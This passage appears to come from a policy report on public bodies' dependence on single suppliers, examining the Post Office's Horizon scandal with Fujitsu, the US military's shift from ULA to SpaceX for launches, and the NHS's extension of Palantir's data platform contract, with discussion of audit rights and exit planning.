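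At Seema Misra's trial in October 2010, the Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and her defense argued that Horizon might be to blame. In the weeks before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a newly found bug that had affected about 60 branches. They noted that correcting branch accounts remotely might raise questions about tampering. The jury heard none of this, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it didn't explain her shortfall, but it would have undermined the claim that any fault in Horizon would be obvious to the user.

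### How the High Court got the evidence

Subpostmasters succeeded in challenging the Post Office only by suing as a group. Alan Bates and 554 others brought a civil case, and the court began managing their claims together in March 2017. The case gave them a judge who could order disclosure and enough money, from a commercial litigation funder, to hire their own computing expert. They had lacked both as individual defendants.

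The Post Office resisted handing over the error log, saying first that it was irrelevant and then that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants eventually obtained the log and a huge number of Fujitsu's fault reports, and their expert searched them for errors that could affect branch accounts. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff there had changed branch data remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct parts of their evidence about this. Disclosure was still incomplete when the hearings ended, and thousands of earlier versions of log entries came to light afterwards.

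Fraser's *Judgment (No. 6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The original system, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement, Horizon Online, was better but still posed a material risk of false shortfalls, and only the version introduced in 2017 was reasonably reliable. An attached *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the years in which each fault affected branches.

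The judge found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original system, they could also make a change look as though someone in the branch had made it. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that this was possible. From 2009 to 2015, Fujitsu's logs of its most privileged users showed when they had logged on and off but not what they had done. No audit right could have recovered those details, because Fujitsu had never recorded them.

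Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence. They had represented the subpostmasters, so they were not neutral, but the judge was just as critical. He also referred his concerns about Fujitsu employees' evidence to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

The claimants won, but most of the £57.75 million the Post Office paid to settle went on legal and funding costs. The 555 claimants were left with about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each, until the government set up further compensation. Few people accused on the basis of computer evidence could bring a case like theirs.

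### The supplier's failings and the client's choices

Fujitsu supplied faulty software, gave its staff wide powers over branch accounts and kept poor records of how they used those powers. Its employees also gave evidence in criminal cases. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that the Post Office's main technical witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of.

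But the Post Office, not Fujitsu, prosecuted subpostmasters. It chose to treat unexplained shortfalls as debts, to rely on Horizon data in court and to leave the archived records unexamined. After receiving Clarke's advice, it largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not tell the people already convicted what he had found. In March 2019 the judge ruled against the Post Office on the subpostmasters' contract. It then asked him, midway through the Horizon trial, to remove himself from the case, but he refused (High Court).

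The inquiry's first volume also places much of the blame on Fujitsu's client, the Post Office, which "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of the original system, according to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*. Williams found that employees of both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that Horizon Online also had bugs. When the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry updated its website in July 2026, he had not yet published his findings on who was responsible. By the end of November, police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

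A second supplier would not have prevented most of this. The Post Office could have prosecuted people with another company's faulty data, and the defendants would have had no more right to inspect it. But dependence on Fujitsu probably made the Post Office more defensive. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on thousands of debts and convictions, and on a system the Post Office had no way to replace.

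### Failed attempts to leave

From at least 2006, the Horizon contract's termination schedule, *Schedule E*, obliged Fujitsu to help the Post Office or its next supplier prepare to take over the service. The Inland Revenue had relied on similar clauses to replace EDS, but the Post Office didn't have a successor ready. In 2016 it gave up an attempt to replace Horizon's branch software with an IBM system, and it later dropped a plan to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centers in Belfast.

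In 2021 the Post Office extended the contract to March 2024, with an option for another year. The new terms included a process for obtaining some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, to help the Post Office eventually leave. By then the Post Office was building its own replacement, due in March 2024 at a cost of £200 million. The project fell behind, and its estimated cost rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. The Post Office later abandoned the project.

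In July 2024 Dan Walton, who ran Fujitsu's Post Office account, complained in writing that the Post Office had shown "limited formal engagement" on planning its exit from the contract and was concentrating on an extension instead. He asked it to appoint an exit manager. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in putting this on record, but the Post Office did later extend the contract twice more.

| Extension | Cost | Reason or change |
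|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | £63 million, including £21 million for upgrades | Delays to the in-house replacement |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | £41 million, including upgrades | Time to choose a company to take over Horizon |

The first of these extensions ended Fujitsu's duty to support the Post Office in court cases and prosecutions, according to the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025). The second was a bridge contract, which the Post Office called a "bridging extension".

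In its notice for the second extension, the Post Office (November 2025) explained that Horizon was written in outdated versions of programming languages and combined five systems in one, so another company could not easily take it over. Procurement rules allowed an extension on those grounds if it added no more than 50 percent of the contract's original value. This extension added £41 million, or 4.8 percent. But the limit applies to each change separately, and the contract's total value had grown from about £847 million to £2.48 billion, partly because of inflation.

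The Post Office finally used separate contracts for running Horizon and replacing it. In July 2025 it invited bids for a five-year, £269 million contract to take over the existing system (Post Office), and in June 2026 it signed with the consulting firm Accenture (Post Office). Two months later it hired OneView Commerce to supply new tills and Escher for another component, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. The announcement gave no date for the new system to reach branches.

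At the end of 2026, Fujitsu was still running Horizon. The Post Office had agreed on a handover in summer 2027, several months after the latest extension expires. The Post Office may also be growing dependent on Accenture. When it made a separate award to Accenture without competition in 2026, it argued that Accenture's monitoring and support tools were so embedded and so poorly documented that only Accenture could prepare the system for another supplier.

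### What a workable audit right contains

The Post Office had some rights to Fujitsu's records, much as HMRC had rights to inspect Capgemini's costs. These rights did little to help subpostmasters because only the Post Office could use them, and it often chose not to.

An audit right must start with a duty to keep records. For an accounting system, these would include every transaction, every known fault and every change by the supplier's staff. For an AI system that flags tax returns, they would include the data it received, its answer, its instructions and the exact version of the model. The supplier would also need to keep old versions available, since a newer model might not repeat an older one's mistake.

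Records may show that an error occurred but not why, so an examiner needs access to a working copy of the system to enter the same transactions and see whether the shortfall recurs. This takes expertise that a village shopkeeper doesn't have and HMRC had largely lost by the time it needed to challenge Capgemini. A public fund could pay for independent examiners, so that the right doesn't depend on the accused person's savings or a litigation funder.

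If only the buyer can demand an audit, that right doesn't protect the people affected by a decision when the buyer doesn't want to know the answer. They should be able to start an audit themselves, at the latest when an authority demands money or begins a prosecution.

The examiner's access must not depend on the consent of the supplier or its client. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to look into subpostmasters' complaints. They reported problems and asked for internal prosecution files. The Post Office refused to hand over the full files and ended their appointment in 2015. Legislation could give an examiner a right to the records and bar an authority from relying on a system's output if the records don't arrive by a deadline. Both the supplier and its client would then have a reason to cooperate.

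Suppliers can fairly object that error logs can reveal security weaknesses and trade secrets, that transaction records contain other people's personal data, and that some requests will be attempts to delay paying a justified debt. A court can deal with much of this by appointing an examiner bound to secrecy and limiting the request to the period in dispute. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a similar compromise to the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose basic material such as known-error logs and records of security and changes, and would have to prove the system reliable only if that material raised real doubts. Courts could still accept routine phone and bank records quickly, while a defendant like Misra would see the error log before trial.

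## Military satellite launches: a sole supplier that lost its monopoly

Cable companies almost never lost a franchise, and the Post Office has spent a decade trying to leave Fujitsu. The US military ended its dependence on a single launch company more quickly. From December 2006 it bought launches for its larger satellites only from United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In May 2015 the Air Force certified a rocket made by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now gets more of the work than ULA.

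ULA had a de facto monopoly. US policy required government satellites to fly on American rockets, and only ULA's Atlas V and Delta IV could carry the heavier satellites. Other American companies could apply to compete each year, but none had a suitable rocket.

### Why the Pentagon accepted the merger

In 1995 the Pentagon began the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle program to develop new rockets, intending to choose one company's design. It decided in 1997 to keep two companies because forecasters expected enough commercial launches to support both, according to a GAO official's Senate testimony, *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Chaplain, 2014). The commercial business never appeared, and prices rose. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their launch operations.

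Michael Moiseyev, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned the Pentagon that the Lockheed-Boeing joint venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly", according to MLex's *Lockheed-Boeing joint venture elicits warning from FTC's Moiseyev on monopoly concerns* (2006). The Department of Defense (2006) didn't really dispute this in its reply to the commission. It acknowledged that the venture might raise prices and slow innovation, and judged the promised savings too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the venture because it expected more reliable launches.

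The department wanted to keep two types of rocket so that a failure of one would not ground every satellite. Recovering from a launch failure took seven months on average, and up to 23. If one company owned both types, the military could move a satellite from one to the other without negotiating a second contract. Engineers could also share solutions. Boeing had recently fixed a battery problem on the Delta IV by using Lockheed Martin's batteries, but only after the two companies spent more than two months on contractual issues.

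The department also thought that neither company launched often enough to keep its staff in practice, and that a single workforce would get more practice by handling all the launches. In records from 1973 to 2003, older versions of the rockets had failed less often when they flew more often.

The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) accepted the loss of competition between the two companies and set conditions on related markets instead. For example, ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, and its parent companies had to consider rival rockets fairly. The commission thought a new competitor would need many years and more than a billion dollars, then several successful flights before the government would buy from it. It mentioned SpaceX as a possible entrant but considered its timing and reliability uncertain. SpaceX formally objected to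 the merger in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006).

The launches were reliable. By early 2014, the Atlas V and Delta IV had flown 67 consecutive successful missions, according to GAO's *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement* (2014). But that run began in 2002, four years before the merger, and Pentagon studies attributed it to stricter engineering checks introduced after several failures in the late 1990s. The merger may have helped, but the record doesn't show how much.

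### Paying for capacity as well as rockets

The Pentagon paid ULA under two kinds of contract. One bought rockets at a fixed price. The other paid for launch pads, engineers and other staff to keep ULA ready for eight launches a year. Satellites often arrived late, and the Pentagon didn't want the staff, whom officials called a "standing army", to disperse in the meantime.

The capacity payments came to about $1 billion a year, according to SpaceNews. That is $125 million per launch with eight launches a year, or $250 million with four, before the cost of the rocket. The contract reimbursed ULA's costs and added a fee, so ULA had little reason to economize, much like an electric utility under rate-of-return regulation.

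Critics called the payments a subsidy. The payments could also give ULA an advantage over a new competitor. Since the Pentagon had already paid for the staff and launch pads needed for eight launches, ULA could leave most of those costs out of a bid, while a rival would have to include its own. An Air Force spokesman denied that the government's investments had tilted the competition.

In 2012 the program breached a legal limit on cost growth. Its cost per launch had risen 58.4 percent above the original 2004 projection, according to Aviation Week's *Massive EELV Cost Growth Detailed In Report To Congress*. GAO later found that the unit cost had risen 222 percent over two decades from the program's first full estimate, according to SpaceNews.

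The program's total estimated cost also roughly doubled, to $70 billion, but this overstates the increase in prices. Officials attributed the growth partly to ten more years of operation and 60 more launches, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO: EELV Program To Cost $70 Billion Through 2030*. The U.S. Air Force's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014) gives a total of $58.6 billion in 2012 dollars for 163 launches, or about $360 million each, including the fixed costs.

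### The cost data the Pentagon gave up

When the Pentagon supported the merger, it promised to control ULA's prices by obtaining auditable cost data. But in 2007 the Air Force waived the requirement to provide this data for 104 of Boeing's subcontractors, whose orders were worth more than $1.4 billion. Boeing had bought the parts in bulk on commercial terms, and officials thought the government might not have got such good prices itself. HMRC made a similar trade when it gave up benchmarking in return for savings. The Pentagon also reclassified the launch program in 2007, which greatly reduced the cost reports it had to send to Congress.

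GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2011) reports that every audit of ULA's pricing since the merger had reached an adverse opinion, with auditors finding 20 to 60 percent of the costs unsupported or questionable. The Pentagon couldn't show that the prices were fair, though this doesn't mean ULA overcharged by that much. The Pentagon didn't even know what a single launch cost, because ULA didn't have to divide expenses such as fuel and transport among launches.

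The Pentagon also relied on ULA for advice on how to buy from the company. In 2009 and 2010, ULA surveyed about 50 of its suppliers, saying in the cover letter that the goal was to "justify" a new purchasing strategy with steadier orders. ULA suggested four risks that suppliers might list, then presented those four to the Pentagon as the suppliers' main concerns. "We wanted certain answers," a ULA official told GAO. Pentagon officials used the survey to support a large multi-year purchase without asking to see the underlying data. Because the Pentagon had little independent information, ULA could influence the decision without bribing anyone.

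### How SpaceX broke the monopoly

Congress required full cost reports again from 2012, and these revealed the breach. By then the Pentagon was also gathering its own data on engine prices and subcontractors' costs, and SpaceX was close to having a suitable rocket. In December 2013 the Pentagon agreed to buy 35 rocket cores, the main body of a launch vehicle, from ULA over five years. It expected to save $4.4 billion compared with an earlier budget. GAO thought the prospect of competition had probably helped the Pentagon negotiate. The Air Force's forecast of the average cost per launch, in current dollars, fell from about $465 million to $415 million in a year.

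The Pentagon set aside up to 14 other launches for competition, but early in 2014 the Air Force cut that number by about half. SpaceX sued in April, arguing that the Air Force should have opened more of the 35-core purchase to rivals. In January 2015 the Air Force agreed to hold more competitions, and SpaceX dropped the suit. The purchase from ULA went ahead. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015.

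The table shows some of the contracts that followed. The prices are in current dollars, and some missions are much harder than others.

| Year | Company | Launches | Total, $ million | Average, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SpaceX | 1 GPS satellite | 83 | 83 |
| 2017 | SpaceX | 1 GPS satellite | 97 | 97 |
| 2018 | SpaceX | 3 GPS satellites | 291 | 97 |
| 2018 | ULA | 2 other military missions | 352 | 176 |
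| 2020 | ULA | 2 military missions | 337 | 169 |
| 2020 | SpaceX | 1 military mission, plus new infrastructure | 316 | 316 |
| 2026 | SpaceX | 18 military missions | 1,600 | 89 |

ULA didn't bid for the first contract, so SpaceX set that price without a rival offer. These prices also aren't directly comparable with the earlier $360 million average, which included heavier rockets and the cost of keeping capacity ready. But ULA's prices also fell, which suggests that the military gained from competition even on launches SpaceX didn't win.

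### What made entry possible

Other customers had financed much of SpaceX's growth. NASA began paying the company in 2006 to develop a way to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and eventually spent $396 million on this. In 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. SpaceX also sold launches to satellite companies. The three Falcon 9 flights that the Air Force was assessing for certification in early 2014 had carried a Canadian research satellite and two commercial communications satellites. The FTC had seen the need for a track record as an obstacle, but these other customers let SpaceX build one without first winning a large military contract. A frontier lab with plenty of private customers could likewise survive without a government's business.

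ULA's suppliers and the Pentagon officials who ran the program had reasons to keep the arrangement. But Senators Carl Levin and John McCain asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon would introduce competition, and Congress could demand information that the program office had stopped collecting. ULA's position became harder to defend after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, because its Atlas V rocket used a Russian engine.

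SpaceX could also take its complaint to court, though it needed a credible product first. A federal judge had dismissed the company's earlier antitrust suit against Boeing and Lockheed Martin in 2006, when SpaceX had no rocket ready to compete.

Finally, the Pentagon could buy launches one at a time. Unlike Williamson's cable company, a launch company doesn't leave behind a network that its successor has to buy. The military could have SpaceX launch one GPS satellite and keep using ULA for everything else. Preparing a satellite for a different rocket takes work, but the program required standard connections between satellites and rockets. In 2014 the Air Force also paid for studies of how to fit two kinds of satellite to the Falcon 9. The 35-core purchase put this advantage at risk by committing most of the next five years' work to ULA.

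### Paying to keep a second supplier

The Air Force then used public money to prevent another monopoly. In 2018 it agreed to pay ULA up to $967 million toward a new rocket, the Vulcan, and it also funded rockets by Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman. In 2020 it awarded 60 percent of its next launches to ULA and 40 percent to SpaceX. The contracts covered more than 30 launches (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*).

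Guaranteeing the runner-up a large share of the work weakens price competition but keeps the runner-up in business. In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over launches from the Air Force, awarded contracts for 54 launches. SpaceX was to receive 28, ULA 19 and Blue Origin seven, according to *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms* (Albon, 2025).

SpaceX's share was worth about $5.9 billion, or $210 million a launch, and ULA's about $5.4 billion, or $280 million a launch. If SpaceX had flown ULA's 19 missions at its own average price, the government would have saved about $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the total award. This is a crude estimate of what the second supplier costs, because ULA's missions may have been more difficult and SpaceX might have charged more if it had expected to win every mission.

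### Whether the military now depends on SpaceX

In February 2026 a solid rocket booster malfunctioned on the Vulcan, the rocket flown by the second supplier, ULA, during a Space Force mission. It was the second such fault since 2024, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ULA’s Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026). The satellites reached orbit, but the Vulcan stayed grounded for nine months. ULA planned to resume flights on November 13, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). ULA had retired the Delta IV in 2024 and committed its last Atlas Vs to other customers, so it had no other rocket to offer as a backup.

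SpaceX took over much of the work. The Space Force gave it six of ULA's launches (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026), and NASA moved a space weather mission to its Falcon Heavy (Dinner, *Vulcan Centaur swapped out again*, 2026). SpaceX also won the 18 launches in the last row of the table and expects to complete them by the end of 2027 (Smith, *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders*, 2026).

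These transfers show the value of having two suppliers, since the satellites would otherwise have had to wait for the Vulcan. But a Falcon 9 failure in the same months would have left the military with very few ways to launch. The military has therefore become somewhat more dependent on SpaceX, because of circumstances rather than contract terms.

A dispute in June 2025 had already shown the political risk. After Musk attacked his budget bill, President Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man had specifically threatened military launches, but Musk controlled those as well as Dragon. Neither threat was very credible, since SpaceX needed the revenue and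 the government had few substitutes. According to The Wall Street Journal, a government review that summer found that agencies couldn't cancel most of SpaceX's contracts because the work was too important.

The government may also find it harder to judge SpaceX's prices if competition weakens. GAO's August 2015 report *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* warned that the move to fixed-price competition would give the Air Force less information about costs. This matters less when several companies bid, because their offers show what a launch should cost.

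The Space Force is still trying to attract more bidders. In July 2026 it allowed two startups, Impulse Space and Relativity, to compete for some launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). SpaceX plans to phase out the Falcon 9 as its much larger Starship enters service, according to Slashdot's *As 'Falcon Heavy' Launches, SpaceX Plans Dragon and Falcon 9 Phase Out* (2026). The military will then have to certify Starship or find another rocket, and SpaceX will largely determine the schedule.

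## Health data in England: Palantir and the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) is trying to bring in competition after several years with one supplier, as the Pentagon did with launches. Its Federated Data Platform combines data on waiting lists, operating schedules and hospital beds, and runs on software from the American company Palantir. Ministers could have let Palantir's contract end in March 2027, but they had no replacement ready. On November 16, 2026, they extended it to March 2029 and promised a new competition.

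NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, bought the platform from a single consortium led by Palantir. This gives Palantir de facto exclusivity over the platform, though no law makes it the NHS's only data supplier and hospitals may use other companies' tools.

### What the platform does

English hospitals keep their data in many systems that don't work well together. To schedule an operation, staff may have to check one system for the patient's needs and another for a free operating theater. The platform sits on top of these systems and shows their data in one place, as Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament. It doesn't replace patients' medical records.

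The platform has many separate copies, rather than a single national database in which one body would hold everyone's records and decide who could see them. Each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) and each integrated care board (which plans and pays for health services in its area) controls the data in its own copy. NHS England has a national copy for planning, and local bodies are supposed to remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share with it. This spreads control of the data but doesn't reduce dependence on Palantir, because every copy runs on the company's software.

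The separation has also been less clear in practice than on paper. At a hearing in June 2026, the MP Martin Wrigley said that identifiable data passed through a staging area on its way to the national copy, and that Palantir engineers had administrator access there. Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, replied that access was time-limited and logged. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that she still apologized because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, an independent watchdog, incorrect information about who had access. A separate team inside NHS England audits the access logs, so patients depend on the buyer to check itself, as subpostmasters depended on the Post Office with Horizon.

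### From a £1 offer to a £330 million contract

Palantir entered the NHS in 2020, when it offered to help manage Covid data for £1. The chair of a House of Commons committee later asked the company about concerns that it had bought its way in, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Paid work followed, and *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* puts the total value of its pandemic contracts at £60 million, all awarded without competition.

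NHS England then decided to hold a competition for a permanent platform, but the process ran late. In the meantime, it paid £11.5 million to extend the existing deal, according to HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract*. The extension was a bridge contract, like those at the IRS.

The NHS had good reason to accept almost free help in an emergency, but doing so gave Palantir a head start. Its engineers learned how NHS data worked, and NHS staff learned to use its software. In a later competition, a rival could match a low price more easily than it could match that experience.

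The competition was open to any eligible company, and several assessors scored the bids, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. Palantir won in November 2023 with four partners: Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. Gill told MPs that officials had looked for British companies able to do the work and found none. Ben Coleman, an MP on the Health and Social Care Committee, said that Palantir had "lowballed" to win and that the NHS was then locked in. His charge is hard to test without the losing bids. Even if Palantir made the best bid, its earlier work may have helped it do so.

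The contract is usually valued at up to £330 million over seven years. The official notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), lists a value of £182 million and an end date in February 2027, so the £182 million probably covers only the first term. If so, about £148 million would be left for the four optional years, or £37 million a year. Wrigley gave a figure of nearly £500 million for the services in a debate recorded in Hansard (2026).

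None of these figures shows the full cost to the NHS, because hospitals also spend their own money and staff time connecting their systems. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told the committee the total local cost was "not well established". A trust could join because the national contract covers the software and find out only later what it costs to keep using it.

### What the NHS owns and what it rents

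NHS England and Palantir deny that the health service is locked in. The contract bars Palantir from selling NHS data or using it to train an AI model. It also lets NHS England export the data at any time and take control of the service in an extreme emergency. NHS England owns the canonical data model, a common set of definitions that lets hospitals describe dates, beds and patients in the same way. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the existing product on which the platform is built.

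| Part of the platform | Who has the rights | If Palantir leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | NHS bodies control it | The NHS can move it |
| Canonical data model | NHS England | A new supplier can use it |
| Tools the NHS built or commissioned | NHS England | The NHS keeps its rights but may have to rebuild the tools |
| Foundry | Palantir | The NHS needs a substitute |
| Palantir's know-how | Palantir, according to Wrigley | A new supplier has to build up its own |

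Configurations, such as a hospital's rules for ranking patients on a waiting list, are hard to place in the table. The NHS may own the rules, but the rules may rely on features of Foundry that another company's software lacks. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has its own box. Hospitals build things with the vault's tools, and if they change banks, they leave some of those tools behind. He thought the risk was greatest for organizations that had few digital tools before they joined, since they have gained the most from the platform and have the least to fall back on.

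Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, raised a related concern about the data model. NHS experts supplied much of the knowledge behind it, but the company's engineers also worked to fit it to Palantir's format. Shadbolt urged the committee to get a warranty that the model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property. The NHS can't be sure how portable the model is until someone tries to run it on another platform.

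NHS England also points to its Solution Exchange, which is meant to let other companies offer applications for the platform. Shadbolt doubted that a rival could yet use it to challenge one of the existing products. Even a successful exchange would add competition only among applications, which would still run on Foundry. The Pentagon had the same problem when it added model suppliers but kept Palantir's platform.

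NHS England says its own employees now build and run many of the national tools. That should make it easier to change supplier, as long as those employees stay. But the government has asked integrated care boards to halve their costs, and Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the platform, accepted that the boards and NHS England would have fewer digital staff. Hennessy said the NHS already relied too heavily on suppliers' skills, a weakness HMRC also had under Aspire.

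Greater Manchester is the best evidence that alternatives exist. Its care board combined products from several suppliers, so it can replace one without losing the rest. Its system also includes data from family doctors and social care, and Hennessy said it could match anything Palantir's platform does for a care board. He helps run the system, so he has an interest in defending it. More importantly, hospitals need different tools from care boards, and Greater Manchester's hospitals use the national platform. The example shows that the NHS could buy part of the service elsewhere, but not that a complete replacement is ready.

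### What the benefit figures measure

The case for keeping Palantir depends partly on how well the platform works. Gill said it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures, and Bhayat said 94,000 had benefited from its cancer tools. By the end of March 2026, 117 of England's 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were using the platform and reporting benefits, compared with a contractual target of 100. Another minister had said the benefits could eventually reach £2.4 billion.

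The figures for operations come from comparing a hospital before and after it adopted the platform. According to Foxglove (2026), a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, NHS England warns in its own notes that the comparison can't establish "cause and effect" because it doesn't control for other changes.

Suppose a hospital carried out 1,000 operations a month before it joined the platform and 1,080 afterward. The before-and-after method gives 80 extra operations a month. But if similar hospitals without the platform went from 1,000 to 1,060 over the same period, only 20 of the 80 could reasonably be credited to the platform. The problem is serious here because many hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic. Wrigley said that Chelsea and Westminster, one of the most successful users, was measuring its progress against the period immediately after the pandemic.

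Waiting lists can also mislead because they can shrink without the remaining patients being seen any sooner. The platform helps staff find people on the list who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing them shortens the list and saves staff from chasing patients who don't need an appointment.

Foxglove found that about a third of trusts using the platform's tools were carrying out fewer operations than before. This is a useful correction to the national totals, but like the official figures, it does not show whether the platform caused the change. Those hospitals might have done even worse without the platform, or they might have lost surgeons or closed operating theaters for repairs.

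Sarah Scobie, a researcher at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, gave the committee perhaps the fairest summary: "I don't think we know yet." She expected mixed results, because joining the platform exposes errors in a hospital's data that take time to fix. The government's major projects authority has rated the platform green, which means the program is on track but doesn't show whether patients are better off.

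Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation. NHS England awarded the work only in February 2026, two years after the platform contract began, and the final report is due in 2029. Ministers therefore had to decide on the extension without the report, and they may also have to choose the next supplier before it arrives.

### A break clause without a replacement

The contract started in March 2024 and committed the NHS to three years. NHS England could then extend it by two years, and after that by one year twice, up to March 2031. The decision point in early 2027 was the contract's first break clause. NHS England had to give 90 days' notice to leave, so it had to decide by December 2026.

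Political pressure to leave the contract grew during the year. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir's role an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Reuters' *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). The Health and Social Care Committee also urged ministers to find an alternative, citing public mistrust and a lack of evidence for the platform's benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, asked its members to limit their use of the platform. Many critics object to Palantir's work for the US military and immigration authorities, but hospital patients who share that objection can't choose a different data supplier.

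The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from the June hearing, shows why the NHS had little power to act on these objections. Bhayat said the original process had taken more than 15 months from business case to contract. But the review of whether to extend would finish in early autumn, about six months before the term ended. When Coleman asked repeatedly whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027, Bhayat said he was waiting for commercial advice.

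The committee's chair, Layla Moran, then asked whether the NHS had a program of work to prepare for leaving. Gill said yes, but Bhayat explained that this was the contract review itself. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, said officials could assess the technical risks of a move only after they had run a procurement and knew the winner. This makes a break clause hard to use, because the NHS can't judge whether leaving is safe without running a procurement, and it had not planned to run one unless it first decided to leave.

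Thompson expected an exit to take one to three years. He said the NHS would also have to stop adding features to the old platform while the new one caught up. Palantir could therefore reasonably expect ministers to choose two more years of a service they disliked over the risk of disrupting hospitals.

In early November, the ministers' review concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report described in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026). Campaigners thought this misread the contract. Hegarty (2026) pointed out in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that the exit schedule obliges Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after termination. The NHS didn't need a replacement by March 2027, because Palantir would have had to help until as late as March 2029.

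The extended contract will end on the same date. The main difference is that ending the contract would have committed the NHS to finding a replacement within two years. Under the extension, Palantir keeps its ordinary role, and ministers can still change their minds.

Hegarty's argument weakens the claim that leaving would have caused an immediate crisis, but it doesn't show that two years would have been enough. If a new procurement also took 15 months, only nine months would have remained to move more than 100 hospital trusts to another system. Ministers had a reasonable case for caution by November 2026, but mainly because nobody had begun looking for a replacement earlier.

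### Whether Palantir will leave in 2029

The health minister James Frith told MPs that the extension was "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, reports that formal procurement will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. The government wants the new platform to use open standards and to work with many other systems. It also hopes to buy more British technology, though foreign companies may bid.

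The timetable leaves little or no time for a handover. An 18-month procurement that starts in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, about two months before the contract ends. One that starts in December 2027 would finish in June 2029, three months after it ends. Unless the 18 months include the move to a new system, the NHS will probably need Palantir's help beyond March 2029. The exit schedule could provide up to two more years of support, until March 2031, the last date in the original contract.

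Preparation could shorten the handover. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), a campaign group's account of the decision, says a transition process will begin in January 2027. NHS England could use the months before the formal competition to list which tools depend on Foundry and try moving one or two hospitals' copies to another company's software. This would give bidders a better idea of the work involved and provide the NHS with the tested alternative it lacked in 2026.

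The NHS's plans could make leaving Palantir harder. Its planning framework, published in October 2025, says that all trusts and care boards should be using the platform by the 2028–29 financial year, which ends in the same month as Palantir's contract. Gill and Bhayat told MPs that this was not a mandate and that organizations with better local tools could keep them. Even so, 170 trusts had signed up by June 2026, and 139 were live. If the NHS does leave, each hospital that joins before 2029 will have to be moved, and its staff will have to learn a second new system soon after the first.

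The government has not settled whether Palantir may bid again. Thompson said in June that nothing prevented the company from bidding for any government work, but Frith didn't say whether this would apply to the new contract. Gill had told the committee that procurement could not rest on "political preference or opinion", so ministers would need more than Palantir's reputation to exclude it. She accepted that a breach of UK or international law would count against a supplier.

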